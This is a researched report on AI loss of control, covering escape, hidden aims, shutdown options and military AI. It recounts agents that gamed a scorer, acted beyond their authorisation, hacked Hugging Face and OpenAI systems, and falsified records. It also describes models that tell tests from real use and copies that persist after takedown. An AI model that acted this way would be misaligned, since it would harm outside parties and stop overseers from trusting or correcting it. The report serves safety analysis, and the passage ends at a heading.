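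An AI system could keep people from regaining control by copying itself to other machines. It would have to get its weights out or rebuild them, find machines that can run them, and keep replacing lost copies for as long as people keep removing them. Frontier agents have attempted the early steps in controlled tests, but replacing copies quickly enough to survive a determined effort to remove them would be much harder.

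### Hidden aims

People are unlikely to delete copies of an AI system or shut it down until someone thinks there is a problem. Somani and colleagues note that detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. They warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

Tests before release have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Running more tests helps little if a model can recognise them all by the same clue. Suppose each test has a 20% chance of exposing a hidden aim. If ten tests are independent, the chance that they all miss it is about 11%. If the model recognises every test in the same way, that chance could stay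 close to 80% however many tests the developers run.

Good behaviour is also weak evidence that an AI shares its operators' goals when misbehaviour would fail. If a supply agent with the wrong goal expects the staff to win any confrontation, it has about as much reason to obey as an agent that shares their goals. The two would behave differently only once the first had a good chance of winning, and the staff may then learn too late which one they have.

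An AI system could also keep hiding after people discover it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containment, which stops an incident from continuing, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. He warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, or deceive or persuade people into letting it survive. If people restored the networks before removing these copies, they could lose control again. They would therefore have to decide how long to keep the networks down without knowing whether any copies remained.

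It would be difficult for an AI system to hide its aims until it was too late to intervene. The system would have to keep the same aim for a long time, know which situations are safe to act in, and avoid leaving evidence in records that other people or programs can inspect. A mistake by one copy could expose all the others. Even a system that hid its aims perfectly could still be easy to switch off if it ran on one server and had no permission to do anything important.

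### Too fast to stop

Some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions, even if nobody hid anything. Gruetzemacher suggests that many interacting AI systems, without any of them being hostile, could compete automatically for resources and drain an energy supply or a financial market before people could intervene.

People need several steps to respond, and an AI could keep copying itself in the meantime. Suppose a government takes 12 hours to notice a problem, 24 to work out what it is, and another 12 to decide and act. If the number of copies grew by 50% a day, it would multiply by 2.25 over those two days. If it doubled every six hours, it would multiply by 256, provided enough hardware was available.

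Officials may spend much of the time available to respond working out what is happening. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US security officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Correctly identifying who was responsible emerged as a key need in shaping the international response, since the right response to an escaped program could be a terrible response to an attack by a foreign state, and vice versa. The lack of an agreed threshold for declaring an emergency, which Somani and colleagues also identified, could delay the response by further hours.

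A machine can respond at machine speed if people have decided beforehand what it should do. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically after sharp falls, and nuclear reactors have emergency shutdown systems. Gruetzemacher recommends similar circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, because an accident stops once something breaks the connections that sustain it. He thinks people need a planned series of escalating measures against an adversarial system, because it can adapt to their actions. These measures begin with closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, then move to closing networks and denying access to computing power. At the most extreme, authorities would shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Because people must authorise these steps, speed is the biggest problem in the cases where automatic circuit breakers are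 least reliable.

Physical processes also limit how quickly an AI system can do harm. A supply agent may be able to redraw an army's delivery plan in a second, but the trucks still take all night. Mistakes that people can undo the next morning are mostly a nuisance. Speed therefore makes control hard to regain only if the system can do irreversible harm before people can respond, and nobody has installed a working way to slow or stop it.

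### Too useful to switch off

Dependence on an AI system can keep people from regaining control of it, even when they know where it is and how to stop it. Gruetzemacher classifies such dependence, including gradual disempowerment, as accidental loss of control.

A simplified calculation shows why people might hesitate to switch a system off. Suppose that switching off a suspect system would certainly cost $100 billion, and leaving it on might lead to $1 trillion in damage. On cost alone, it is worth switching off only if the chance of that damage is above 10%. If hospitals, ports and banks had working alternatives, and the shutdown cost only $20 billion, the threshold would fall to 2%. A society that prepares for outages can therefore justify a shutdown on much weaker evidence. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that resilient food, medicine and power supplies would make leaders more willing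 to order drastic measures if needed.

Many people would be reluctant to shut down an AI system because doing so would immediately harm identifiable people in order to prevent a disaster that might never happen. Firms that profit from the system would press to keep it running. Armed forces in the middle of a war could find even a short interruption unacceptable.

Barnett rates societal dependence as difficult to reverse, one grade below the "almost impossible" he gives a released model. That ordering seems right, because people can relearn how to plan a convoy, keep spare equipment, or switch systems off one region at a time. People would stay trapped by dependence only if all these partial remedies were missing or too slow, and if the harm from doing without the system stayed greater than the danger they saw in keeping it.

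### Measures of last resort

If ordinary containment failed, governments might consider global measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three, considering only measures that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. It assumes an extreme case in which an AI system has spread around the world or is about to, can keep going without human maintainers, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat.

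The most violent way to try to regain control is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a field above 75% of the peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. By Vermeer's rough estimate, covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions. Even then, nobody knows how much computing equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded. The pulses might badly damage the electricity grid, which would cut off power to both the AI and the people fighting it. Without agreement in advance, other nuclear states could not distinguish the explosions from a first strike, so the attempt could start a nuclear war.

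Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but still extremely disruptive, because finance, industrial control, public safety and military functions all use it. Vermeer considers disrupting the system that directs traffic between networks, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically cutting connections. The directory looks like the most practical target, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States and the other three are in allied countries. But stored copies of the directory would keep much of the internet working for about a day, and a capable AI system might use numerical addresses directly. Cutting cables and closing exchange points would slow traffic without stopping it, because traffic could take too many other routes. At best, a shutdown would contain the AI, and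 people would still have to hunt down copies of the AI without the internet to help them coordinate.

Vermeer's remaining option is to use other software against the rogue system. One kind of program, which he calls digital vermin, would multiply and use up the computing power that the rogue system needed. Another, hunter/killer AI, would find and delete its copies. This would do less direct damage to infrastructure, and Vermeer thinks it relatively more likely to work, but nobody has shown that such tools could beat a sophisticated opponent. People could also lose control of the hunter, and restricting it enough to prevent that might leave it too weak to defeat the rogue system.

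Vermeer concludes that, in the worst case, existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, so preventing such a crisis is paramount. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he says would probably be better wherever people could identify specific targets. He also thinks that planning with other countries in advance could create options that no single government has in a crisis.

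### Why control might be recoverable

To operate worldwide, an AI system would need a great deal of equipment that people currently own. Gruetzemacher holds that it would need data centres, networks, robots, production and power, though it might survive locally with fewer of these. Barnett reports that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power, and that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. These data centres and factories can be located, their owners identified and their electricity use measured.

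The concentration of chips in large data centres does more to limit what a rogue system could do than to guarantee its removal. A few chips in a warehouse could keep a copy running, but they couldn't support 10,000 automated researchers or direct an army. Barnett expects the absolute number of chips outside large data centres to grow unless governments intervene, so this advantage may not last.

People would also have AI systems to use against a rogue one. Vermeer notes that a hunter/killer AI could use whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to gather computing power from scattered devices and get past their defences. If capability depends closely on computing power, this advantage might make up for the restrictions that keep the hunter under control. Tarsney's results suggest that strong defenders could also reduce a system's motive to go rogue. But the defending systems have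 to be trustworthy. If they come from the same developer as the rogue system, or went through similar training, they may share the flaw that made it go rogue.

The most direct evidence concerns early, small failures. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. It asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. This suggests that people who discovered such a deployment in early 2026 could probably have shut it down.

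METR also expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the following months, so its judgement is not a lasting reassurance. The companies could withdraw from the exercise without public notice and could redact their own information. METR admits that needing to stay on good terms with them affected some of its decisions.

Small failures would give developers and governments a chance to practise finding and stopping rogue systems before one becomes too capable. But the failures they see may not be representative, because they are least likely to catch the best-hidden systems. Developers and governments also have to tell each other what went wrong. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider making developers report AI risks and possible incidents. Without such a requirement, a company could contain a rogue agent and repair the fault without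 telling anyone, while its competitors kept running agents with the same fault.

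## What have AI systems done so far that bears on the danger?

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet escape human control, partly because they could not sustain the necessary behaviour for long in the real world. By then, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier, but they still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer tasks. Such an agent might hide one shortage from the staff at the bridge, but they would probably find out within days.

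Five months later, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a three-day attack on another company's computers, although nobody had told them to. People stopped the attack, so it did not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, but it does make part of their February judgement look out of date.

### How long can an agent keep working?

METR measures AI agents by their 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it could not be more precise. The figure is not directly comparable with the half-hour in February, which refers to tasks that agents complete reliably.

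Completing a task half the time is a low standard for a system trying to escape control, since one mistake could expose it. Suppose, as a simplification, that an agent is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of a task. With a 16-hour horizon, its chance of completing a task of t hours is then

P(t) = (1/2)^(t/16)

The agent's chance of success on a task of 160 hours, or four working weeks, is 1 in 1,024. To have a 99% chance, it would have to stick to tasks of about 14 minutes.

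Many agents working at once could change this. If 1,200 agents each attempted the 160-hour task independently, there would be a 69% chance that at least one succeeded. The real chance could be much lower, because copies of the same model tend to fail in the same places. It could also be higher if the agents shared their progress, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, because no single agent would then have to complete the whole task.

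### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. OpenAI gave its account of the attack in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how the agents behaved. Two METR staff wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

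OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. One of its tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program and bring back a string of characters as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate from each other and off the internet. It also switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers, accounted for roughly 5% of it.

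The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were impossible. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help on a shared server that supplied software to all the agents. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the server as a message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

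METR found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct string for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the string, so they spent days looking for ways to disguise their cheating. This led them to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked.

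OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a main reason for the attack, whereas METR thinks understanding the scorer mattered more than stealing answers. On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they were worried about and they already had answers that would have passed.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in the whole campaign.

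The agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems. They could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised and then joined it anyway. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% quickly took part. One agent paused because it was about to harm real infrastructure. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. But some agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data.

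### Why OpenAI took so long to notice

OpenAI had several chances to discover what its agents were doing before they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and some unauthorised internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not grasp how significant the message board was |
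| 27 June | A security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the shared server, and investigators found unauthorised administrator access | Staff took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data |
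| 19–20 July | An alert flagged unusual account activity | Staff stopped the tests and connected them to the break-in |

Hugging Face had already stopped the attack on 13 July by cutting off the attackers' access, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to trace the attack to its own agents. Hugging Face did not know at the time who the attackers were.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company had such monitors in July but was not running them on these tests. The estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident and improving its monitors to catch this kind of behaviour.

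Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it could shut the agents down, but it needed nine days to find every running version, even though it owned the computers and had full authority over them. In the first hours of 20 July, staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July they believed they had shut down everything that used the same family of unreleased models. On 29 July they found and shut down one more version, which was getting little use but had not been hiding.

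METR's outside investigation was limited in several ways. OpenAI set the period that METR could examine, agreed with METR on seven questions, and could redact non-public information. METR could not run the unreleased model itself. It had so many long records to analyse that it relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. It did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Most of what outsiders know about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, although the company had little to gain by inventing them.

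### Tampering with the evidence

The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 records, or roughly 7%. In these cases, an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The examples METR found were all small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out that it had missed less obvious ones.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because the agents' deception was usually aimed at the automated scorer. Greenblatt reports that it rarely seemed aimed at people. A typical example from the worst cases was an agent that proposed a malicious software change with a misleading description. The agents also showed little sign of trying to falsify their written reasoning, so investigators could learn a lot from it about why they acted as they did.

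But a false record misleads its readers whatever the reason it was falsified. If the supply agent at the bridge altered a fuel log to get a better score, an officer who used that log to plan a convoy would be misled just as badly as if the agent had meant to deceive her.

### Other breaches during tests

Agents from companies other than OpenAI have also attacked outsiders. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that malicious code from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. According to Axios, Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

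In August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported what it called a serious incident in one of its security tests. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out a hacking campaign against real people, according to *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, a Romanian news story by Știrile ProTV based on Guardian reporting.

These cases make it hard to blame the problem on one company or one unusually persistent model, but they are not a random sample of what AI agents do. In this kind of test, developers ask a model to hack something, often with its safeguards turned down. If the boundary between the test and the real world is faulty, the model may attack a real target because it has no way to tell that the target is real. The failure at OpenAI was different, because agents there wrote that they were outside the scope of their task and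 carried on.

### Incidents in everyday use

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, runs a Loss of Control Observatory that looks for incidents outside tests. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, explain that behaviour seen in tests may not occur in real use, so policymakers also need evidence from outside tests. They searched for scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, in AI conversations that users had shared on the social network X. oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* (2026) reports that they found 698 incidents in more than 180,000 transcripts between October 2025 and March 2026, with a 4.9-fold rise over the six months.

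Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 since the start of the year. In some cases, AI systems imitated their users' writing style to give themselves permission to act. In another case, a personal AI agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class in Australia so that its own user could have the place. The agent apologised but could not put the stranger back on the list.

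The Observatory counts a case as a loss-of-control incident if clear evidence suggests scheming or related behaviour. This bar is much lower than in most of the definitions discussed earlier, since it doesn't require serious harm or any difficulty in regaining control.

Its counts also depend on what people notice and post. Roughly,

reported incidents = uses × rate of misbehaviour × share noticed × share posted

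Reports of misbehaviour by AI agents could double from one month to the next without any change in how the agents behave. This would happen if people used the agents 20% more, noticed 20% more of the misbehaviour, and were 40% more likely to post about what they noticed. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, and the publicity may well have encouraged people to report their own experiences that month.

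The Observatory thinks its figures are too low, and it is probably right. Most of this year's reports came from software developers, who are unusually likely to check what an agent has done and to discuss it in public. A clerk whose agent skipped an approval step might never find out. Companies also have incidents that no customer sees. METR found dozens of these across the major AI companies for its Frontier Risk Report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

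Other methods give very different totals. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of all kinds of harm involving AI, added 148 incidents from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), less than half the Observatory's count for July alone. The Observatory's figures are good evidence that this behaviour happens outside tests, but not of how often it happens or how quickly it is becoming more common.

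### How serious were these events?

Every one of these events appears to be a deviation, the mildest degree of loss of control on the scale that Stix and colleagues developed at Apollo Research. The gym booking plainly belongs in that category. The attack on Hugging Face would have had to cause about $1.4 billion in losses to rank higher, and stolen credentials, four copied repositories and some rebuilt servers are very unlikely to have cost that much. The Anthropic breaches and the Institute's incident also seem to fall far below the threshold.

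The attack's persistence makes it a weaker fit for this category, because a deviation is supposed to be easy to contain. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access within about two days of their reaching its production servers, but OpenAI didn't stop the tests until 19 or 20 July, and in the meantime agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, uses a scale based on warning signs instead. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* puts the OpenAI, Anthropic and AI Security Institute incidents at Level 2. The Institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines this level as isolated incidents in real use, or several consistent research findings. One of the scale's developers explains in a *Q&A* (2026) that people may start to lose the ability to reverse the situation at Level 4. Both scales therefore rate these events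 as recoverable, although the Institute's scale presents them as more of a warning.

### Faulty tests or an early warning?

Much of what happened at Hugging Face came from how OpenAI set up its test. OpenAI had trained the agents to persist, and they were stuck on tasks that nobody could solve. It gave them fewer safeguards than customers' agents have and did not monitor their reasoning. OpenAI later found that its standard ChatGPT setup and instructions could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. If the cause was an unusual and badly designed test, better isolation and monitoring should prevent most repeats.

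But the behaviour started before this test, on more routine tasks. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open, and it tried to break through the shared server to reach the internet. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left the first note asking other agents for help. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication and attempts to get around restrictions became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had rewarded some of this cheating. This is the goal misspecification described earlier, which a safer hacking test would not have corrected.

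The incident also provides some evidence about instrumental goals. OpenAI describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting access, credentials and information because these might be useful to the group. Some took risks that would probably make them fail their own task so that others could learn how to cheat. The goal of passing a test was enough to lead the agents to acquire access to other people's computers. But wanting enough access to cheat is very far from wanting power over humanity, so Thorstad's objection to the stronger claim still stands. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in different circumstances.

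The hundredfold reduction is less reassuring for a large number of agents than for a single one. If safeguards cut an agent's chance of trying to break into something from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2,000, a company running 100,000 agents with safeguards would still expect 50 attempts. At OpenAI, one request for help was enough to start a message board that 1,200 agents ended up using. Ordinary work rarely involves impossible hacking tasks, so the real rates might be far smaller, but a company would have to know them before relying on them.

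These events most clearly change the February judgement on capability. By July, agents had combined hacking, coordination and record tampering against two companies' defences for several days. They got around the limits of any single agent by leaving notes for others. The agent that started the message board passed its work to a successor with a larger budget, which then handed out hundreds of assignments.

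The agents did not show that they could survive people's attempts to stop them. They had gained access to other companies' machines, but they were still running as part of OpenAI's tests, which OpenAI could end. When many runs ended early on 12 July, including those of every main coordinator METR had identified, activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. Ending the tests would not stop a system that had copied itself to other machines.

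OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which seems fair. The attack was small, people could reverse most of it, and the conditions were unusual, but training had produced the underlying behaviour and several earlier warnings had not stopped it. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI companies responded to the summer's incidents by locking down their systems, but that their ability to detect a loss of control still lags behind what AI can do. In July, OpenAI found out what the agents were doing only after an alert about unusual account activity, even though the agents had written it down in plain English.

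## How much of warfare is already automated?

None of the agents in these incidents controlled a weapon, but armed forces already use AI at most steps of an attack. Machines do much of the searching and sorting before a strike, and they often steer drones in the last seconds of flight. People still make most decisions to attack. According to AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), autonomous weapons are not yet widely used, although analysts have reported them in Russia's war in Ukraine and in US attacks on Iran. Software that helps choose targets is much more common.

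### Finding a target

Drones and satellites collect far more images than people can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar said that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research organisation.

The US military's main decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, built largely by the software company Palantir. Its computer-vision models, which learn to recognise objects in images, search satellite pictures and drone video and draw boxes around possible targets. Analysts then check the labels. Maven also puts information from many other sources on one map. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 such sources. Drew Cukor, the first director of the project behind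 Maven, said that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

A building that Maven marks with a yellow box does not automatically become a target. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with lists of places, such as schools, that nobody may strike. Maven also draws on military databases, so it can repeat their errors.

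During the US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab. The building had once been part of the military base next door, but was fenced off at some point between 2013 and 2016. A preliminary Pentagon investigation suggests that the Defense Intelligence Agency missed the change. Defense One infers that Maven let planners move faster than they could check their data. This is plausible, but the error was about ten years old, so slower planners could have made the same mistake unless they compared the database with recent images.

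### From target to order

Planners next match each target with a weapon. Maven ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike, and a user can order the attack from the same screen. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of possible strikes. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Guardian report that Palantir's system also evaluates the legal grounds for a strike automatically. It is unclear how much the lawyers rely on that evaluation.

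Some stages are still slow. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that planning daily air missions follows a decades-old 72-hour timeline. Software might shorten it, but much of the data needed is kept in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

US policy leaves the choice of targets to people. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". After a strike, users watch the effects on live video, and Maven helps them assess the damage.

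### More than 1,000 targets in a day

RUSI, a British defence research institute, also attributes the campaign's best-known figure, more than 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours, to Cooper. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) gives a similar figure, but neither source provides an independent count. The figure also includes every target US forces hit, whether software had just found it or an analyst had listed it years before.

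CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before Maven. Cooper said the first day was nearly double the scale of the 2003 assault on Iraq. If both comparisons refer to the number of targets struck in a day, they can't both be right, because Cooper's implies that forces without Maven struck about half as many in 2003, well above the tenth that CSIS says was possible.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. These results come from exercises, though, and do not establish how often either cell picked the wrong target.

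### How long does each target get?

If n reviewers are on duty at all times and forces strike N targets in h hours, the average time available to review each target is

t = 3,600 × n × h / N seconds

Suppose a cell of 20 people works in two 12-hour shifts, so ten are always on duty. The table compares this cell with a single person who must approve everything, using three rates of attack. The first is Cooper's figure for the first day. The second is the average for the following 11 days, based on the total of 5,500 targets he gave on 11 March. The third and fastest is 1,000 strikes in an hour. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), an article calling for binding rules on autonomous weapons, says the US reportedly hopes to achieve this rate.

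| Rate of attack | One person approves every target | Ten reviewers divide the targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
| About 410 a day | 3.5 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 1,000 in an hour | 3.6 seconds | 36 seconds |

These figures illustrate the trade-off and do not estimate what happened in Iran. Staff may have examined many fixed targets, such as bases, for months before the war. But checks go out of date, as the one at Minab did, so somebody still has to confirm that nothing has changed.

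The averages may also overstate the time available for each target, because reviewers spend time on targets they reject. If they rejected two proposals for every one they accepted, ten reviewers would have had less than five minutes per proposal on the first day.

An officer at the headquarters by the bridge took 20 minutes to check a target properly. At that pace, checking 1,000 targets a day would take 14 officers on duty around the clock, which a large military could easily provide. Checking 1,000 an hour would take 334. Careful review is therefore possible at the first day's rate of 1,000 targets, provided that enough people share the work and no single commander has to examine every target.

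Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, said that AI does the initial screening so that analysts can concentrate on verification, according to Jewish World Review's *War Games*. Commanders could use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. Hehir writes that operators in Gaza spent "mere seconds" verifying and approving a strike, which would leave time for little more than reading the recommendation.

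### Automation bias

More time helps only if reviewers use it to question the software. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking other evidence.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but sometimes wrong. People without the aid monitored the instruments better. Those with it missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its bad advice when it contradicted both their training and other instruments that were always right.

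In an experiment closer to military targeting, published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, but this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Training might therefore reduce automation bias, though a short course could conceivably make it worse. The experiment with 2,784 people described earlier suggests that workload matters too.

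These experiments do not measure how often trained officers accept bad targets in wartime. Officers know that a mistake could kill people, which might make them more careful, but they also work under more pressure than volunteers do.

Even modest automation bias could matter at this scale. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, and human reviewers check them all. Ten bad targets get through if the reviewers catch four in five of the mistakes, and 40 get through if they catch only one in five.

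### Drones that choose a target themselves

In Ukraine, both sides widely use drones that, once a remote pilot has picked a target, lock on to it and steer themselves through the final stage of the attack. According to a CSIS report summarised in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, people remain in charge of Ukraine's attack decisions, and drone swarms that coordinate independently are still at an early experimental stage.

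There are two prominent claims that drones have killed people without a person approving the attack. One emerged on 10 June 2026, when a report said that Ukraine had tested ten drones in a "Terminator mode" near the town of Chasiv Yar. The drones supposedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI, and killed Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the test reportedly took place around mid-2024.

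The claim that Ukraine used AI-controlled drones to kill Russian soldiers comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Ukraine bans fully autonomous final targeting of people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, so the government would have a reason to stay silent even if the claim were true. Drones that cut their link may also leave no operator logs or video. One developer's account is reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't establish that the attack happened.

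The evidence is better for a Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported for The New York Times that operators had programmed it to fly to a particular gas station and then choose its exact target, most likely propane tanks. The Insider adds that it failed to get around a nearby building and exploded. If this is right, the victims died because the drone couldn't steer well enough to reach the target it had chosen.

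Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian investigators think the drone was autonomous. It flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals. The drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers costing a few hundred dollars each, but no antennas for contacting an operator.

A drone without an antenna may have chosen its own target, or it may have flown to preset coordinates, which doesn't require a pilot either. The software is stronger evidence of autonomous targeting. Ukrainian officials say the drone's computer was unencrypted and held terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of objects the drone had been trained to attack.

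Almost all of this evidence comes from the Ukrainian side. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed from their photographs that the computers were its own, but the article does not show the drone that killed the three people. An independent examination of that drone's code could do the most to settle the question.

Ukraine is also testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets on their own, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza says nobody has reported deaths from attacks by these systems.

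### A drone boat on the end of a rope

A machine can also endanger people without choosing a target. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of a California harbour during a US Navy test. The unmanned vessel's engine came on, and the vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the boat's captain from the water, and he declined medical attention.

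DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson who said the vessel had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not say whether the command came from a person or a technical fault. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone-on-drone boat collision off California* reports that it came from a person. In August 2025 Reuters quoted an unnamed source with direct knowledge who blamed both software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the vessel's own systems and outside software.

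Hehir writes that the drone had escaped human control for three minutes. Neither the Navy's statement nor the Reuters report includes that detail, so it is better treated as an illustration than as an account of this accident. According to the Navy, the vessel carried out a command that nobody had meant to send, in which case a vessel that followed commands more reliably would still have capsized the support boat.

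A few weeks later, a drone boat stalled during another Navy test. While staff tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit the stalled one and vaulted over its deck. Reuters reported that the Pentagon then paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, a supplier of control software for some of the vessels.

### China's programmes

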